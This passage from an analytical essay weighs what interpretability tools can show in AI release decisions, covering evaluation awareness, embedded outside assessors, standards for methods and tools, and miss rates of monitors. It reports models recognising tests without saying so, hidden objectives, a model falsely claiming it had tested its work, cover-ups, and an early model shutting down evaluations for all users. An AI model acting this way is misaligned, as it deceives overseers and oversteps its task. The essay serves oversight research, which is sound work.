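The result most relevant to a release decision concerned evaluation awareness. In automated audits, the verbalizer found signs of it in 7.6% of the model's turns and ambiguous signs in another 9.4%. In most of the 7.6%, the model's text didn't mention it. In about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions, the rate was 0.3%. A probe for the same property agreed only weakly with the verbalizer, so at least one of them measures it poorly.

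Anthropic then suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested and repeated the audits on an early version of the model. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, especially cooperation with human misuse, but stayed below the rate for unsteered Opus 4.6. The researchers also steered with random vectors as a control. If the model had behaved far worse when it was less able to recognise a test, its good results in the other audits would have been much less valuable as evidence. The researchers used a white-box tool here to check the behavioural evidence, which is less ambitious than using one to replace it.

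The tools were less useful for explaining where the reckless behaviour came from. Anthropic found it hard to tie the changes during training to particular representations. In some cases, searching the training data for the phrases and commands involved worked better.

Two months later, Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went on general release with classifiers that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5 went to trusted partners without those restrictions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair again attributes this arrangement to the model's capabilities. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware of breaking rules when it took reckless actions, and that it often recognised tests and graders without saying so.

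That card includes a case much like that of Alder, the invented coding assistant. The model said it had tested its work end to end when it had not. Anthropic lists this among the model's shortcomings compared with human researchers. A reviewer can confirm such a fault from the logs without reading the model's activations.

The reviews of Mythos Preview and its successors cited capabilities and safeguards as the reasons for limiting access. Interpretability results may have influenced the judgement that the risk from misalignment was low, but that judgement also drew on audits, monitoring of internal use and outside testing. No stated reason implies that a clean interpretability result is enough to clear a model.

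### What outside assessors can check

A developer that reviews its own model chooses the tools, the test cases and which results to publish. Outside assessors could reduce this problem if they have enough access. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements for Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out their tasks and the rules for publication.

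Goodfire is the one whose task is interpretability. According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), its researchers will use its own platform to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs and to work on alignment. The findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements. Goodfire will also publish findings as the work progresses.

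This arrangement suits a tool for generating hypotheses, because OpenAI's researchers can follow up each lead. It is a weaker basis for an independent verdict on a release. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, though he welcomes the extra help. Goodfire's independence is also open to question. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI considered buying the company, which Anthropic has backed. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down, which counts somewhat in its favour.

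The assessors can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research says OpenAI may ask it to remove even the evidence behind a conclusion, though not simply because the conclusion is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the removal affects what readers can judge. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential.

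Such a right would be particularly useful for interpretability. Suppose an assessor reports that a probe misses 3% of false reports, and OpenAI redacts the description of the test set. Readers then can't tell whether the 3% comes from real coding sessions or from a thousand copies of the same planted fault. They should at least know that the description was redacted.

Restricted access can also limit what assessors find. Apollo's pilot involves six people for four months, in part to test whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect a model working against its developers. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports Apollo's complaint that OpenAI narrowed the pilot, which could prevent a definite answer.

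Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors start from a developer's safety claims and try to verify or falsify them. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, with detailed reports at least every quarter and a clear route for escalating concerns. An assessor inside Alder's developer could test a claim such as "this probe misses fewer than 5% of false reports in customer sessions" by choosing sessions and checking the reports in them against the logs. The claim "our interpretability tools found nothing concerning" gives an assessor much less to test, because it could be true even if the tools never detect anything.

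### Standards for a method and standards for a claim

Sanchez and Yu, two researchers at Berkeley, proposed a general standard for interpretability methods in November 2026. Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, grade a method on five tiers, and each tier demands stronger independent evidence than the one before. The initials of the tiers spell TRUST. The last column applies them to a tool that reads Alder:

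| Tier | Main demands | Counterpart for Alder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task-aligned foundations | The model performs well, the explanation matches its internal logic, and the information is useful for the task | A reading matches what Alder computes and bears on the release |
| Rigorous epistemic grounding | Independent experts can review the output efficiently, with blinding and negative controls | Reviewers judge real NLA descriptions mixed with descriptions from unrelated sessions |
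| Unifying semantic understanding | The explanation is stable under small changes, and different people understand it the same way | "Deception" means the same to the engineers and to the executive who approves the release |
| Scope transferability | The method works on dozens of varied tasks and recovers known answers in controlled settings | The tool finds many faults that different teams planted in different ways |
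| Targeted prospective validation | Someone acts on the explanation and confirms a useful result | The developer removes the suspected training data, and the false reports stop |

The main example is a method that extracts interactions between genes from a large collection of decision trees. In a study of a heart disease, researchers mixed the method's top-ranked interactions with middle-ranked and random ones, and biologists reviewed them without knowing which were which. Reviewers of language models could easily do the same by mixing a tool's descriptions of one session with descriptions from other sessions. If the reviewers find the wrong descriptions just as convincing, their impression that a description fits is weak evidence that it is accurate.

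The framework grew out of that same method, so the method's high grades are weak evidence that the tiers are right. A more serious limitation for release decisions is that TRUST grades methods in general. A tool could satisfy every tier by leading researchers to many real discoveries and still miss most hidden objectives. Sanchez and Yu ask for sensitivity and worst-case error, but they apply these measures to the predictions of the model under study. A reviewer who wants to clear Alder needs the same measures for the interpretability tool.

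Under another proposal, from May 2026, interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. The probe that detected money instead of lies would have appeared to meet all three criteria until somebody tested it on honest statements about money. The standard therefore protects a developer only if somebody runs the test the claim is most likely to fail.

Lan and colleagues' guidelines are meant to make individual interpretability studies open to audit. To audit a circuit study, an auditor would need to know the prompts, the kind of ablation and how the researchers averaged the scores, since each can change the result. Such an audit can show that a study supports its stated conclusion, but the developer still has to show that the conclusion applies to the model and decision at hand.

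### Aviation's rule for tools

Aviation regulators set requirements for a tool according to the errors that its failure could let through. The standard for software on aircraft is DO-178C, which RTCA, a US standards body, published in 2011 with a companion document on tools, DO-330. A tool needs qualification if engineers use it to eliminate, reduce or automate a step that the standard requires, unless they check everything it produces.

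The required rigour depends on how the tool could do harm and on the worst effect of an error in the aircraft software. Level 1 is the strictest and level 5 the least strict:

| Role of the tool | Catastrophic | Hazardous | Major | Minor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Its output becomes part of the aircraft software, so it could insert an error | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| It could miss an error, and engineers rely on it to drop or reduce some other step | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
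| It could miss an error, and engineers keep the other steps | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The last two rows can describe the same tool. Suppose it checks source code for a certain kind of error. If engineers still do all their other checks, a miss removes one layer of protection. If they skip some testing because the tool found no errors, a miss removes two layers, and the standard can require more.

Interpretability tools fit this scheme fairly well. An NLA that only suggests hypotheses about Alder needs little evidence if people check them. A probe used as an extra monitor belongs in the last row, but it moves up a row if the developer cites it as a reason to read fewer transcripts or run fewer behavioural tests. If the developer steers Alder during deployment to keep it honest, the steering tool becomes part of the product and could introduce its own faults.

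Aviation's method of qualifying tools doesn't carry over. An aviation tool has written requirements, such as the errors it must detect, and engineers can test it against them with known examples. Nobody can yet supply confirmed examples of strategic deception for testing a detector. Developers also have no agreed scale for the harm a faulty model could do. Matching the evidence to the consequences is still useful, and it explains why calling a tool "validated" means little until someone states what people will stop doing because of it.

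### Can a clean result clear a model?

The case against relying on a clean result has four premises:

1. A clean result can clear a model of a fault only if reviewers know roughly how often the tool misses that fault.
2. Miss rates come from cases where researchers already know the answer.
3. Those cases have to resemble the model under review.
4. For present tools, nobody has shown that they do.

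If all four are true, a clean result from a current tool cannot clear a model for release by itself. There are two good objections to this. Developers release models based on behavioural tests, whose miss rates are also unknown. And weak evidence can still be useful, especially if it is independent of the other evidence.

Reviewers need a miss rate because a clean result can lower the probability of a fault almost to nothing or hardly change it, depending on how often the tool misses faults. The objection about weak evidence is right that a clean result is some evidence of soundness even without an exact figure, as long as the tool flags faulty models more often than sound ones. But reviewers have to know how strong that evidence is before they can let it decide a release, so the premise holds if "clear" means clearing a model on the tool's result alone.

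When reviewers combine several kinds of evidence, a tool's overall miss rate matters less than its miss rate on faulty models that pass the other tests. Suppose there are 200 faulty models, and behavioural tests catch 180 of them. A white-box tool catches 30% of the faulty models, or 60 of the 200. If all 60 are among the 180, the tool adds nothing. If its errors are independent of the tests' errors, it should catch about 6 of the remaining 20. If it is especially good at detecting models that behave well only when they recognise a test, it could catch all 20. A mediocre tool that catches what the tests miss would be more useful to Alder's reviewers than an excellent one that catches only the same faults as the tests. To find out which they have, they should measure the tool on faulty models that have already passed the behavioural tests.

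The premise about known answers has an exception in principle. For some small networks, Wu and colleagues used an explanation to prove a minimum accuracy without trying every input. A proof that a language model never pursues a hidden objective would make a miss rate unnecessary, but nobody can produce one, and it isn't clear how to define a hidden objective precisely enough to prove its absence.

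Developers could also make more use of real incidents as test cases with known answers. Nobody planted the faults, and the logs show what the model did. Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents during internal use of Mythos Preview. In one, a researcher asked an early version to end a single evaluation, and it took down similar evaluations for all users. A developer could mix transcripts of such incidents with ordinary transcripts, run a fixed tool on all of them, and have someone who doesn't know which is which interpret the results. If the tool caught all of 36 independent incidents, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate would be about 8%. The published case studies are less informative because the researchers already knew something had gone wrong when they examined the features.

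Even such a test would cover only incidents that somebody noticed. The faults nobody noticed may also be the hardest to read, so the true miss rate could be higher than 8%.

A release decision should require test cases that resemble the model under review. The comparison with behavioural tests is most useful for this requirement. Anthropic's automated audits had trouble imitating long sessions on networked computers, so they did not make clear beforehand how severe the incidents with Mythos Preview could be. Behavioural tests can also miss rare faults. When Anthropic monitored coding sessions, it found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts. A test with 10,000 similar sessions would have less than a 1% chance of including one.

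A model could in theory exploit this by misbehaving so rarely that no test catches it. To check whether Mythos Preview could do this, Anthropic told it to take a harmless action 1% of the time. In 4,000 attempts without help, it never took the action. When the prompt suggested a method for making random choices, it took the action 18 times. This is some reassurance about deliberately rare misbehavior, but not about faults that are rare because only unusual circumstances trigger them.

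Behavioural tests can't clear a model for release on their own either, and it would be inconsistent to demand a miss rate from interpretability tools but not from them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which Transluce staff will examine how well OpenAI's own evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

Interpretability evidence requires every assumption that behavioural evidence does, plus one more. If Alder reports its tests truthfully in 10,000 real sessions, the developer has observed the behaviour that matters and has to assume only that later sessions will be similar. If a probe finds no sign of false reports in the same sessions, the developer also has to assume that the probe still measures what it is supposed to measure after retraining. But the probe may help when the assumption about similar sessions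 fails, such as when the model recognises a test.

The last premise, that nobody has shown the resemblance for present tools, isn't true of all of them. Kramár and colleagues measured the miss rates of their cyberattack probes on several kinds of request. But these probes classify what users send, so a low miss rate doesn't show that the model is free of hidden faults. Alder's developer could also validate a detector of false reports against the test logs, but the developer can use those logs to check Alder's reports directly and hardly needs the detector to clear Alder.

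The premise is well supported for hidden objectives and strategic deception. The training method greatly affects how easily a tool can read a planted quirk, white-box tools helped least on the hardest models in AuditBench, and agents with an NLA usually failed to find the hidden objective. Reviewers therefore can't put a useful upper limit on the miss rate for these faults, which they have few other ways to check for, although the results don't prove that the tools would fail on a natural fault.

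Neither a clean result from a current interpretability tool nor a clean set of behavioural tests should be enough on its own to clear a model of hidden objectives or strategic deception. Both can contribute to a case for release that also includes close monitoring and limits on what the model can do and who can use it. These safeguards matter even when a model seems well aligned. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but thought it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released, because people give a more capable model harder tasks and more access.

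### Why an alarm can block a release

One real fault is enough to block a release, so a tool can be good enough for blocking releases but useless for clearing them. Suppose an activation oracle indicates that Alder plans to hide failed tests. The developer finds two such cases in the logged transcripts and reproduces the behaviour in a fresh session. The developer now has evidence of the fault that doesn't depend on the oracle's reliability, so it would hold even if the oracle missed 90% of faults and raised frequent false alarms.

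An unconfirmed alarm is much weaker evidence. If a review uses 100 detectors, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, and their errors are independent, 63% of sound models will set off at least one. A rule that any alarm blocks the release would therefore stop most sound models, and reviewers would soon look for reasons to ignore it. A pipeline that flags the top 1% of transcripts can't support such a rule, because it would be expected to flag some transcripts even from a sound model.

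Some faults may also be hard to confirm. If Alder hides an objective well enough, the logs will look normal, and the tool's reading may be the developer's only evidence. Requiring outside proof would then make the tool useless in the situation that most justifies having it. A temporary hold is a reasonable compromise when the possible harm is severe. Meanwhile, the developer can run the tool on a sound control model, try prompts that ought to expose the objective and search the training data. The length of the hold should depend on the downsides of waiting, the harm a real fault could do and the tool's false-alarm rate.

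Confirming a fault doesn't show how to remove it. Anthropic found that features related to transgressive actions encouraged such actions in some contexts and prevented them in others, apparently by making the model more aware that the action was a transgression. Suppressing a feature because it is active during bad behaviour could therefore make the behaviour more common.

If developers repeatedly change the training in response to a tool's alarms, a later clean result from that tool will be less reassuring, as it would be after training on the tool's flags. Anthropic never used feature activations as a direct training signal, but it sometimes fixed training problems that its monitoring had revealed, which is a sensible use of the information.

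### How much to expect from better tools

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a future "brain scan" that would have a high probability of finding problems like deception and power-seeking. He expects such scans to become a key part of how developers test and deploy the most capable models, and sets a goal of reliably detecting most problems by 2027. He also compares interpretability to a test set kept apart from training, and warns that optimising on its outputs would destroy its independence.

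This is a forecast about future tools, so the weaknesses of present ones don't refute it. The four premises suggest how to tell whether Amodei's goal has been met. People who didn't know the answers would have to use the tools to find most faults in a varied collection of natural and planted cases. But a tool that finds most problems may still miss the one that matters, so finding most of them would be a low standard for clearing a model that could cause a catastrophe.

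Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argues that neither interpretability nor black-box methods are likely to provide highly reliable safeguards against deceptive systems much more capable than today's. Interpretability methods make errors, and researchers can't easily show that they have overlooked nothing in a model. He still wants interpretability as one of several layers of defence. His position fits the evidence on present tools well, but it depends on the layers failing in different cases, and developers have to measure whether they do.

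Other critics doubt that the more ambitious kind of interpretability deserves so much effort. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), argue that a large model may be too complex to explain in terms a person could grasp, and recommend studying broad patterns in its representations instead. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), questions whether interpretability can deliver audits for deception and suggests other approaches to safety are more promising.

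Comparisons with black-box methods partly support these critics. A developer with a fixed budget may learn more about Alder from better questioning or a search of its training data than from another SAE. The criticism is less persuasive as an argument against all use of model internals. Probes take little compute to run and can be validated for narrow tasks, and suppressing a model's awareness of being tested gives reviewers information that ordinary questioning can't easily provide. Neither method requires a complete explanation of the model.

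### Minimum evidence for each use

The table below combines these arguments, the proposed standards and the test results. No regulator or developer has adopted it. Following aviation's rule, the required evidence gets stronger as the potential harm from a wrong reading increases.

| Use | What a wrong reading could cause | Minimum evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suggesting hypotheses | Reviewers waste time or neglect better leads | In blinded trials, reviewers find more real faults with the tool than with strong black-box methods alone, for the same effort |
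| Corroborating another finding | Reviewers become too confident in a wrong explanation | The reading would be unlikely if the explanation were wrong, as matched controls show, and the tool doesn't share the errors of the other evidence |
| Monitoring a deployed model | Faults go unnoticed, or staff stop responding to alarms | Both error rates at the threshold in use, measured on current traffic and the current model, with checks on a random sample of unflagged sessions |
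| Blocking a release | The developer delays or withholds a sound model | Confirmation that doesn't depend on the tool, such as reproducing the fault. For a temporary hold, a severe alarm and a known false-alarm rate on sound models |
| Clearing a release | The developer releases a model with a serious fault | For each fault that matters, an acceptably low upper bound on the miss rate, from varied planted and natural cases that passed the behavioural tests. The developer also runs the tool on the final version of the model and has other evidence that it is safe |
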